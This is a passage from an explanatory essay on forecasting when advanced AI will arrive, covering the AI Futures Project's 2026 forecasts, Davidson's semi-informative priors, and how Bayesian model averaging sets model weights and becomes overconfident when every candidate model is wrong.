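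The three methods use different data, namely METR's tests, survey estimates of how much AI helps engineers, and company revenue. The forecasters also have to guess separate targets for task length and revenue. The methods still overlap somewhat, because the surveys and the tenfold annual revenue growth both come from Anthropic, and both figures will probably rise if a company's coding AI suddenly improves.

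The three methods share the rest of the model. They use the same projections of computing power and human labour, which Halstead says nobody had updated since December. They also use the same estimate of current uplift and the same equations for how AI speeds up AI research. All three treat effective compute as a single number that determines ability, an idea that the AI Futures Project itself calls "increasingly fraught". If effective compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will move later.

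The same people also chose the parameters for every method. They say they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo says he didn't do the sums in his head, but someone who has worked on these forecasts for years will have a good idea of which doubling times lead to which dates. Under the NRC's rules for earthquake studies, the calculated hazard is hidden from experts to avoid this kind of bias. The forecasters also had plenty of room for judgment, and in both new methods they replaced the growth rate in the data with a slower one. These choices are defensible, but the agreement between the methods is partly agreement between the forecasters' adjustments.

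Differences between the forecasters support the same conclusion. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same three methods available, but Kokotajlo's final median for the AC is 26 months earlier than Lifland's. Some of this gap comes from parameter values and some from adjustments outside the model. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how quickly coding agents would improve. The agreement is therefore mostly between methods run by the same person, which makes it modest evidence that the methods are right.

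### Adjustments after the model has run

None of the three forecasters adopted the mixture's output unchanged. Their final forecasts for the arrival of an AC in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

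Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier because events had closely followed the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland moved it later, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had also chosen a later date than the project's previous model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. He adjusted the new model's date by less because he and his colleagues had tested the model more thoroughly.

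The model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He had some reasons to expect an earlier date, including unpublished results on AI's *research taste* (its judgment about which experiments are worth running). He weighed these against unknown factors and the possibility that poor reasoning or unreliable behaviour would hold AI back even as its technical skill grew.

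His adjustment works like the residual hypothesis described earlier. Let r be the probability that the model is wrong in some important way, and let $q_{2030}$ and $q_{2035}$ be the chances of an AC by each date in that case. Then

$$0.60=(1-r)\,0.70+r\,q_{2030},\qquad 0.80=(1-r)\,0.90+r\,q_{2035}.$$

If an AC can't arrive by 2030 when the model is wrong, r is one-seventh, or 14%, and $q_{2035}$ is 20%. If r is 25%, the chances of an AC when the model is wrong are 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. Halstead didn't choose between these interpretations, but his figures imply a residual of at least 14%. If he had stated the residual, he would have had to say what he expects if the model fails, and others could have disputed the size of the residual separately from the timing he expects in that case.

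He also used small mixtures for the time between the AC and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He gave equal chances to a maximum of two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. He also gave a 25% chance to a minimum of six months, in case the model had missed some unavoidable delay. Finally, he reweighted the simulated runs so that their AC dates matched his adjusted distribution, so his doubts about the AC also affected the forecast for the later milestone.

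All these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project made this explicit only in August. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some forecasters had explicitly assumed none. A planner who needs an unconditional probability has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If there is a 20% chance of one that would delay the AC beyond January 2030, Halstead's 60% falls to 48%.

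### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the project revised its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into the 1.7-fold speed-up that their model had not predicted. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the AC, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

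Lifland and Halstead both allowed for unknown errors by moving the date later, but the first large error to appear made progress look faster than the model predicted. One case doesn't show that they were wrong to expect delays, but it is a good reason for a residual to include early arrival as well as late.

For this update, the forecasters used several simple extrapolations and a version of the AI Futures Model that keeps only the simulated runs matching METR's estimate. Most results fall in 2027, though extending the trend in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. This agreement has the same weakness as the one in August, because many inputs come from Anthropic, and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than any other source.

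*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives another explanation for the Anthropic data. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-off gain a year later, with little help from AI coding agents. If so, the forecasts from several of the November methods would be too early for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

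## Bayesian model averaging and how it sets weights from data

The AI Futures Project's forecasters set the weights of their three methods by judgment. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) also starts from weights set by judgment, but then raises or lowers each model's weight according to how well that model predicted the data.

### Deriving the weights

Let $P(M_k)$ be the prior weight of model k, meaning the probability that it is the true model before the analyst looks at the data y. The probability that model k is true and also produces these data is $P(M_k)\,p(y\mid M_k)$. Once the data are known, only those cases remain possible, so the analyst divides each by their total to get the posterior weights:

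$$P(M_k\mid y)=\frac{P(M_k)\,p(y\mid M_k)}{\sum_{j}P(M_j)\,p(y\mid M_j)}.$$

The factor $p(y\mid M_k)$ is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the model gave to the data, averaged over the prior for its parameters:

$$p(y\mid M_k)=\int p(y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k.$$

The combined forecast is a mixture of the models' predictive distributions, using the posterior weights. For any two models, the ratio of posterior weights equals the ratio of prior weights times the *Bayes factor*, which is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

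Suppose a company releases an AI system every quarter, and each release either sets a record on some benchmark or doesn't. In a "fixed" model, every release has a 50% chance of setting a record. In an "open" model, the chance is some constant p, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both models start with a weight of 50%. Of the first four releases, all but the third set a record.

The fixed model gave this sequence a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. The open model's marginal likelihood is

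$$\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp=\tfrac14-\tfrac15=0.05.$$

The posterior weights are therefore 56% for the fixed model and 44% for the open one. For the next release, the fixed model still gives a 50% chance of a record. The open model gives two-thirds, by Laplace's rule of succession, and the mixture gives 57%.

The open model lost weight even though it can fit the data better. With p at 0.75, it would give the sequence a probability of 0.105, well above 0.0625. But its prior also covers values of p near zero, where three records in four releases would be almost impossible, and including those values lowers its average probability for the sequence. BMA therefore penalises needless flexibility without a separate rule against complicated models. Enough evidence against the simple model can outweigh this penalty. If the next four releases all set records, the marginal likelihoods become 1/256 for the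 simple model and 1/72 for the open model, and the open model's weight rises to 78%.

Another way to calculate the marginal likelihood is to multiply the probabilities the model would have given each observation just before it came in. For the open model these are 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, and their product is again 1/20. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is therefore the sum of the model's log scores from the first observation onward, including those for the early forecasts, which depend mostly on its prior.

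### Sensitivity to the width of a prior

Those early forecasts make the weights depend heavily on priors that hardly affect the models' later predictions. Suppose the doubling time of some trend seems to be falling by 30 days a year, with a standard error of 10 days. A "steady" model assumes no change at all. A "drift" model allows any yearly change, with a normal prior centred on zero. The two have equal prior weights, and the modeller tries several standard deviations for the drift model's prior:

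| Prior standard deviation | Yearly fall, drift model | Weight of drift model | Yearly fall, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 27 days | 95% | 26 days |
| 100 days | 30 days | 90% | 27 days |
| 1,000 days | 30 days | 47% | 14 days |
| 10,000 days | 30 days | 8% | 2 days |

From the second row on, the drift model's own estimate is practically constant because the data outweigh the prior, but the model's weight still falls sharply. Making the prior ten times wider spreads the same probability over ten times the range, which leaves about a tenth as much near the value the data support. The combined estimate therefore falls from 27 days to 2, although there is no new information about the trend.

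Statisticians call this the Bartlett or Lindley paradox. Steel warns that the sensitivity doesn't disappear in larger samples. More data can outweigh a factor of ten, but they don't remove it. A flat prior over an unlimited range is worse, because its height is arbitrary, which makes the weight of any model that uses it arbitrary too. The exception is a parameter that all the models share, because the arbitrary constant then cancels.

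The remedy is to choose priors that describe what the modeller thinks possible. For a trend that doubles every seven months, a yearly change of 1,000 days makes no sense, so the last two rows are unreasonable. The choice between 30 and 100 days is harder to settle but matters much less. A popular shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), lets the modeller skip specifying a prior but implicitly uses one. It takes the likelihood at the model's best fit and in effect divides it by the square root of the number of observations for each parameter. With 100 observations, each extra parameter therefore divides the likelihood by ten. Steel notes that BIC behaves like a Bayes factor whose prior carries as much information as one observation.

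Prior weights also need care when some models are similar. If an analyst gives equal weight to each of four models, one economic and three near-copies of a compute-based model, the compute-based approach starts with 75% of the weight. Steel describes "dilution" priors that correct for this, for example by dividing the weight equally among approaches and then among the versions of each.

### Guarantees and early evidence

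When the true model is among the candidates (the M-closed case), its BMA weight tends to 100% as data accumulate, as long as the priors meet certain conditions. Steel shows that some popular priors don't meet them. In the M-closed case, the mean of the BMA forecast also has the lowest expected squared error of any point forecast.

Because the log score is proper, an analyst whose beliefs match the mixture also expects it to score at least as well as any single model. This expectation is an average over possible cases, weighted by how likely the analyst thinks each one is. In any particular case, the true model alone would usually score better. Steel quotes the statistician Edward George's answer that this comparison is irrelevant, because an analyst who is unsure which model is correct cannot pick it with certainty.

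BMA predicted well in early tests. In their influential tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) objected to relying on a single model for much the same reasons as Steel. In their examples, BMA predicted data not used for fitting better than single models did. Steel cites similar results from a study of economic growth in 72 countries between 1960 and 1992, with 41 possible explanatory variables. In that study, BMA had a substantially better log score than single models, including the one with the highest posterior probability.

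However, Steel also mentions a 2000 study in which BMA failed to beat machine-learning methods at classification, and anecdotal evidence that it can do worse than ordinary regression when there are few variables to choose from. The favourable tests mostly compared BMA with choosing a single model, so they are good evidence for averaging but weaker evidence that posterior probabilities are the best weights. They also used problems with dozens of observed outcomes, whereas a forecaster of AI arrival has none. The next section covers how BMA behaves when every candidate model is wrong.

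### Updating on an event that has not happened

To compare marginal likelihoods, the models have to predict the same data. AI timeline models often don't, because one may predict the price of computation and another the revenue of AI companies. But all of them give a probability that the event has not happened by a certain date. If model k gives a cumulative probability of $F_k(t)$, the likelihood of "not yet by time t" is $1-F_k(t)$, and the updated weight is

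$$w_k'=\frac{w_k\,(1-F_k(t))}{\sum_j w_j\,(1-F_j(t))}.$$

In the earlier example, a friend is driving to your house, and there is a 70% chance that she took the motorway. She would arrive within an hour 90% of the time by motorway and 30% of the time by the back roads. If an hour passes without her, the motorway's weight falls to 0.7 × 0.1 divided by (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7), or 25%. Her absence is strong evidence against the motorway because she had a 90% chance of arriving by then under that model.

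For AI timelines, the evidence is usually much weaker. In Epoch AI's 2023 exercise, biological anchors and semi-informative priors had the two largest weights, which rescale to 64% and 36% if they are the only models. They gave 8% and 6% for arrival by 2030. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the first weight becomes

$$\frac{0.64\times0.92}{0.64\times0.92+0.36\times0.94}=63.5\%,$$

a change of half a percentage point. Years of waiting would leave the weights almost exactly where the staff's judgment had put them, because both models had thought early arrival unlikely.

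The forecast itself changes more, because each model must also drop the probability it had placed on dates that have passed. The two steps together are the same as conditioning the original mixture:

$$F(t\mid\text{not by }s)=\frac{F(t)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}.$$

With these two models, the mixture gives a 34% chance of arrival by 2050, and reaching 2030 without arrival would lower it to 29%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from removing the years before 2030 rather than from the change in weights. The equation also shows that an analyst can't keep the weights fixed as time passes, because doing so would give a different probability from the one the original mixture implies.

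### Davidson's family of update rules

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of updating to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only yearly figures for the number of researchers and the amount of computation, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. He asked what that person should believe in 2021. All his numbers start from the end of 2020, so they are now out of date.

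If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, then after 64 failures Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which would have made AGI 91% likely within the first ten years. The rule's results also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the 91% becomes 99%.

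He therefore generalised the rule. Each of his *update rules* has four inputs:

- the *first-trial probability*, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds
- the number of *virtual successes*, which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate (fewer virtual successes make it fall faster)
- the date from which to count failures
- the definition of a trial.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

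$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v, the number of virtual successes, is 1. Davidson preferred v between 0.5 and 1. Suppose someone starts with a chance of 1/100 a year and then sees 50 years without a success. One virtual success lowers the estimate to 1/150, which seemed reasonable to him. With 0.1 virtual successes it would drop to 1/600, and with ten it would drop only to 1/105.

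With one virtual success, the chances of failure in successive trials multiply to a simple result:

$$P(\text{no success in }n\text{ trials})=\frac{N-1}{N}\times\frac{N}{N+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N+n-2}{N+n-1}=\frac{N-1}{N+n-1}.$$

The chance of success therefore reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2020, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is 16/(N + 79), which is 4.2% when N is 300.

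The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. He focused mostly on ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures missing from such a list. This comparison suggested a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested an upper limit of 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he doubted that they resembled AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and called all the arguments fairly weak.

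Changing the definition of a trial raised the probabilities. Instead of a calendar year, Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would take place before 2036. He estimated that the number of researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

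The computation figure combined several approaches, including some based on the computation of a human lifetime or of evolution. It relied on Davidson's colleague Cotra for the evolution figure and for hardware prices. An error in her hardware forecasts would therefore affect the two models with the largest weights in Epoch AI's mixture.

### How 64 years without AGI changed the weights

Davidson put a prior over the update rules themselves, which he called a hyperprior, and updated it on the absence of AGI. In one of his examples, three rules that count calendar years from 1956 start with equal weights:

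| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Initial weight | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 33% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

The second column comes from the formula above, with 64 trials. Multiplying it by the initial weights and rescaling gives the weights in 2020. The most optimistic rule lost almost four-fifths of its weight, which reduced the combined probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

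The update was much smaller within the range of first-trial probabilities that Davidson thought plausible. Equal initial weights on 1/100 and 1/1000 became 39% and 61%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 5.2% to 4.4%. Both rules had allowed for a long wait, so the lack of AGI by 2020 did little to distinguish them. Among the rules based on researchers and computation, the most aggressive lost more weight because they had given AGI a higher chance of arriving by 2020. Counting failures only from 2000, when computation comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, removed most of the update.

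The initial weights have to describe what someone would have believed before seeing the failures. An analyst counts the same evidence twice by giving an optimistic rule a low initial weight because AGI hasn't arrived and then updating on that fact.

The hyperprior also included the possibility that AGI can never exist. Non-arrival is certain under this hypothesis, so its weight can only grow as long as AGI has not arrived. Starting from 20%, the weight rose by 2020 to 23% when the alternative was a rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and to 67% when that probability was 1/10. A higher first-trial probability could therefore lower the forecast. For example, 1/10 gave a 5.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/50 gave 7.9%. Davidson considered such large shifts towards impossibility a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities.

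For his final estimates, he chose three sets of inputs and initial weights, and updated each on the absence of AGI by 2020:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Count failures from | 1956 | 1956 (85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (20%) or 2000 (80%) |
| Initial weight: calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight: researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
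| Initial weight: computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight: AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson acknowledged that he set the initial weights by intuition. The updating follows Bayes' rule strictly, but the 18-fold range for 2036 comes mostly from inputs that the absence of AGI could not settle. In a shorter account, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he concluded that the failures up to 2020 tend to rule out a probability above 15% for 2036 but can't justify one below 5%. A lower probability would require other evidence or a belief from the start that AGI was extremely hard.

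He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, which it had not, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Much of the drop comes from losing five of the 16 years, which alone would reduce the estimate to about 5.5%.

The fall is strange, given that AI improved faster over those five years than many forecasters had expected. It happens because the framework uses no evidence about how capable AI systems are. Under the computation rule, faster growth in training runs even adds failures, because every 1% increase that doesn't produce AGI counts as one. Davidson acknowledged that some people would consider the excluded evidence the most important, and he presented his result as a starting point to combine with that evidence. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who moves from 4.6% to an even chance of AGI by 2036 must judge the progress since 2020 to be about 21 times as likely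 if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't.

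## Why Bayesian model averaging picks one model and becomes overconfident

BMA weights each candidate model by the probability that it generated all the data, assuming that one of the candidates did. With a large dataset, one model normally gets nearly all the weight, and the combined forecast is practically that model's forecast. This is desirable if one of the models is true. If none of them is, BMA can assign a probability near 1 to a poor model and discard others that would have improved the forecast.

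### Soft model selection

Thomas Minka calls BMA "soft model selection". Minka (2002), *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, illustrates the difference between selecting and combining models with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and to class "x" otherwise. Each circle is a simple model that labels points inside it "o" and points outside it "x".

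A majority vote of the three circles labels every point correctly. As the data grow, BMA instead gradually shifts all its weight to the circle that makes slightly fewer errors than the other two, so more data make it less accurate. Minka adds that BMA will eventually put all its weight on the better of two models even when the difference is tiny, such as error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

He was responding to *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (Domingos, 2000), which compared BMA with simpler ways to combine sets of classification rules. One of these was *bagging*, which trains each model on a random resample of the data and gives every model one vote. Domingos expected BMA to do best because it is optimal in theory, but its error rates were consistently higher. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues,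 2011) lists Domingos's results for 26 datasets. BMA's average accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 78.7% for bagging and 76.9% for a single model. BMA did worse than bagging on 19 datasets and better on five.

Domingos blamed overfitting, meaning that BMA relied too much on whichever model happened to fit the training data best. Monteith and colleagues describe a case in which one classifier labels 95 of 100 examples correctly and another labels 94 correctly. BMA gives the first 17 times as much weight, which is more than most people would think a single example justifies.

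### Averaging over combinations

Minka's remedy keeps Bayes' rule, but each hypothesis is that a weighted combination of models, rather than a single model, generated the data. In the circle problem, this version of BMA converges on the equal vote.

Monteith and colleagues tested the idea on 50 datasets. For each one, they trained ten decision trees, which classify an example by applying a series of tests to its features. Each tree could have a weight of 1, 2 or 3 before rescaling, which gives 59,049 possible combinations. They used Bayes' rule to weight these combinations instead of the individual trees. They compared the result with BMA, bagging and *boosting*, which trains later trees mainly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

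| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BMA over single trees | 81.6% |
| Single tree | 82.4% |
| Bagging | 82.8% |
| Boosting | 83.6% |
| BMA over combinations | 83.9% |

Drawing the combinations at random, and concentrating on those that did well, raised the last figure to 84.0%. But the averages exaggerate BMA's weakness, because two of the 50 datasets account for about 70% of the gap between BMA and bagging. The advantage of combinations over ordinary BMA was statistically significant, but their advantage over boosting was not.

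BMA is good at finding a true model when there is one. In a separate experiment, the researchers built a problem to suit BMA, in which one component matched the truth exactly. BMA's error was 0.006, against 0.071 for bagging, which kept giving votes to the wrong components.

### The model closest to the truth

When no candidate is true, BMA's weight goes to the one with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If g is the true distribution of each observation and f is the model's, the divergence is

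$$D(g\,\|\,f)=\int g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a model from the true distribution is the amount by which the model's expected log score falls short of the true distribution's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a model with adjustable parameters, the relevant divergence is the one at the parameter values that minimize it.

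The logarithm of a marginal likelihood is a sum of log scores, so the log odds between two models grow by about $D_2-D_1$ in favour of model 1 with every independent observation. If the divergences are 0.10 and 0.11, the expected log odds after 1,000 observations are 10, or odds of about 22,000 to one. The first model gets nearly all the weight even though it is only slightly better, because the weights measure the total evidence that it is better rather than the size of its advantage.

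A mixture of the two models might have a much smaller divergence than either model alone. BMA can't converge to that mixture, because it isn't one of BMA's hypotheses.

### Two equally wrong models

Suppose the observations come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two models have the right variance, but model 1 has a mean of −1 and model 2 a mean of +1. They start with equal weights. An observation x changes the log odds in favour of model 2 by

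$$\log\frac{f_2(x)}{f_1(x)}=\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2}=2x.$$

After n observations, the log odds are twice the sum of the observations. They follow a random walk with a mean of zero, since neither model is better, and a standard deviation of 2√n, so they tend to move further from zero as n grows. One model has more than 99% of the weight whenever the log odds are above 4.6 or below −4.6.

| Observations | Standard deviation of log odds | Datasets giving one model over 99% |
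|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 47% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 63 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

With 100 observations, BMA gives one model a probability above 99% in about four datasets out of five, and in half of all datasets the odds are above 700,000 to one. Which model it favours is a matter of luck, and if the analyst collects another 100 observations, the favoured model changes in one case out of four.

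Unequal prior weights hardly matter, because a 90% prior weight on one model adds only 2.2 to its log odds, compared with a standard deviation of 20.

Picking one model makes the forecast much worse than an equal mixture of the two. Each model has a divergence of 0.5 from the truth, while the equal mixture has a divergence of 0.125. The true probability that the next observation is below zero is 50%, and the equal mixture gives exactly that. BMA usually gives about 16% or 84%, depending on which model it has picked.

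The mixture helps because the truth lies between the models. If their means were +1 and +2 instead, the best mixture would put all its weight on the first model, and BMA would do the same. BMA's tendency to pick one model therefore does little harm when all the models err in the same direction, as all six biological anchors did by assuming slow algorithmic progress.

### Overconfidence in evolutionary trees

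Biologists meet this problem when they use Bayesian methods to work out from DNA how species are related, treating each possible family tree as a model. The first such calculation covered five species of great apes and gave the most probable tree a probability of 0.9999. Researchers now often report the probability of a branch only when it is below 100%, because most are 100%. Yet the same data can give conflicting trees probabilities near 100% under different assumptions about how DNA changes.

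Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use a fair coin to show how Bayesian model averaging picks one model. One model gives heads a probability of 40% and the other 60%, so they are equally wrong. After 1,000 tosses, the first model's weight is between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets. After a million tosses, it is in that range in fewer than 1%.

BMA can also become overconfident in the wrong model when one model is better than the other. If the first model's probability of heads is 42% instead of 40%, it is closer to the truth, and BMA will favour it given enough tosses. With 1,000 tosses, however, BMA still gives the worse model more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets. This error rate stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

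BMA can assign nearly all the probability to one model long before it has enough data to identify the better one reliably. Minka's two models have error rates of 20% and 19.99%. If their errors are unrelated, then after about 500 examples BMA would assign more than 99% probability to one of them in four out of five datasets. It would need more than 100 million examples to pick the better one reliably.

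Yang and Zhu then simulated DNA from four species, which can form three possible trees depending on which species are most closely related. In the true tree, the branch that separates the two pairs was very short. The simulated DNA changed faster at some positions than at others, but the analysis assumed the same rate everywhere. All three models were therefore wrong, though the one with the true tree was slightly less wrong. The simulation produced 1,000 datasets of each length:

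| DNA positions | True tree given under 1% | A wrong tree given over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the data from 1,000 positions to 10,000 made serious errors about four times as common. BMA found the true tree reliably only with a million positions.

This behavior does damage only when the models are both wrong and clearly different from each other. If two models make the same predictions at their best parameter values, their weights can still vary widely from one large dataset to another, but the choice between them hardly matters.

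Yang and Zhu suggest that this is a major reason for the extreme probabilities in published trees. The main alternative explanation is that neighbouring DNA positions change together, so the data contain less information than the analysis assumes. If so, the most extreme probabilities should occur in the parts of DNA that code for proteins, where positions depend on each other most, but the evidence suggests the opposite. The simulations show that wrong models are enough to produce false certainty, but they don't show how much of the certainty in real studies comes from wrong models.

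### Economic models and brain scans

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same behaviour in two influential studies. They used the *bootstrap*, which builds new datasets by drawing at random from the original data, with replacement. If BMA's near-certainty is justified, it should usually persist when the data change this slightly.

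The first study, by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, compared nine versions of a model of the economy that covers seven quantities. Many central banks use versions of this model. One of the nine had a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 new datasets by drawing blocks of consecutive periods, which preserved the links between one period and the next. In 35% of the datasets, one version again had a probability above 99%, but five different versions reached that level across these datasets. Smets and Wouters continued with their basic version, whose posterior probability was 1%.

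The second study used brain scans to test which of three regions first receives the sound of speech, and reported a 100% probability for one of them. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the study's 25 participants 10,000 times. Most of the strong results still favoured that region, but a noticeable share favoured another just as strongly.

When none of the models is true, a result that reverses after resampling is a good warning that luck may have been mistaken for evidence, and the calculation has no other protection against this error. A strict Bayesian could object that a posterior probability depends only on the observed data, so other datasets that might have occurred are irrelevant. This objection is sound if one of the models is true.

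Oelrich and colleagues also derived a formula for how much the log odds vary from one dataset to another. It applies to two linear regressions with normal errors and equal prior weights:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B_{12})=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $B_{12}$ is the Bayes factor, $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the models' best approximations to the true averages, $\sigma^2$ is the error variance that both models assume, and $\sigma_*^2$ is the true one. The term with $H_1$ and $H_2$ measures flexibility that the models don't share. Three things therefore make the weights unstable:

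- The models approximate the truth in very different ways. In the example with means of −1 and +1, the predictions differ by 2 for every observation, so the first term is 4n, and its square root is the 2√n found above.
- Each model has many adjustable parameters that the other lacks.
- The models assume too little random variation. If they assume half the true variance, the standard deviation of the log odds doubles.

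The first condition complicates the choice of models. Draper advised analysts to pick models that "stake out the corners" of what is possible, so that the set covers the real uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues agree that this works if the analyst can also fill in the space between the corners. With only a few widely separated models, extreme weights are likely. AI timeline models are usually few and far apart. For example, a model based on the human brain shares few parameters with one based on company revenue. Such a set is good for a mixture with judgment-based weights but risky for BMA.

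The formula covers only regressions in which both models assume the same error variance. Oelrich and colleagues extended their result to models of several quantities at once and found that small differences between models can matter a lot if they affect a combination of quantities that varies more than the models assume. The economic models in the first study could therefore cause trouble even though each differed from the basic version by only one parameter.

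### A comparison with stacking

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, asked how far the true model has to be from the candidate models before BMA loses its advantage. His version of stacking chose the weights that gave the smallest squared error on data held back from fitting. In the first experiment, three regression models each used three explanatory variables, with none in common. Clarke simulated 100 observations from four true models and measured the squared error of the combined coefficients.

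| True model | BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three candidates | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Two variables from one candidate and one from each of the others | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Two variables from one candidate, one from another and one that none includes | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Two variables from one candidate and two that none includes | 0.54 | 0.57 |

BMA did best when one of the candidates was true. Stacking's errors were 20–32% smaller than BMA's when the truth combined variables from several candidates, because stacking could use more than one of them. In the last case, only one candidate contained anything useful, so combining them could not help, and the two missing variables acted like extra noise. BMA's error was almost the same in all three cases without a true candidate, which suggests that the error depended mainly on the distance from the truth to the nearest candidate.

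Adding models near the truth reduced both methods' errors and the gap between them. In another experiment, every candidate replaced one variable of the true model with its square. BMA had an error of 0.37 with three candidates and 0.24 with five. Stacking, using non-negative weights that sum to one as in a mixture, had errors of 0.31 and 0.21. Stacking also had a lower error when pairs of candidates curved away from the truth on opposite sides. With four such candidates, its error under the same limits on the weights was between 0.84 and 0.88, compared with 0.98 for BMA.

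Clarke also found cases that favoured BMA even though no candidate was true. When the list contained every possible subset of a set of variables, BMA did better than stacking as long as the missing part of the truth resembled something the list could express. Clarke concluded overall that stacking is more robust in the most important settings. The experiments support this for regressions with moderate-sized errors, but Clarke assessed single estimates rather than whole probability distributions, and most of the lists were small and designed by hand.

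### Is the method or the list of models at fault?

Defenders of BMA can answer that the method worked as intended and that the analyst caused the extreme weights by leaving the true model off the list. Yang and Zhu describe this position as treating the weights as "user error". In the example with means of −1 and +1, adding a third model with a mean of 0 solves the problem. Even if the new model starts with a weight of one in a million, it will have practically all the weight after 100 observations in nearly every dataset.

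The analyst could also have found the problem by checking the models against the data. Under either of the original models, the average of 100 observations should lie within about 0.3 of −1 or +1. The actual average would be close to 0, ten standard errors from both predictions. Bayesians recommend this kind of check before relying on the weights, and here it would reject both models. An even better response is to use the larger model that Gelman recommends, a single normal distribution with an unknown mean. After 100 observations, its estimate of the mean would be within about 0.2 of the true value.

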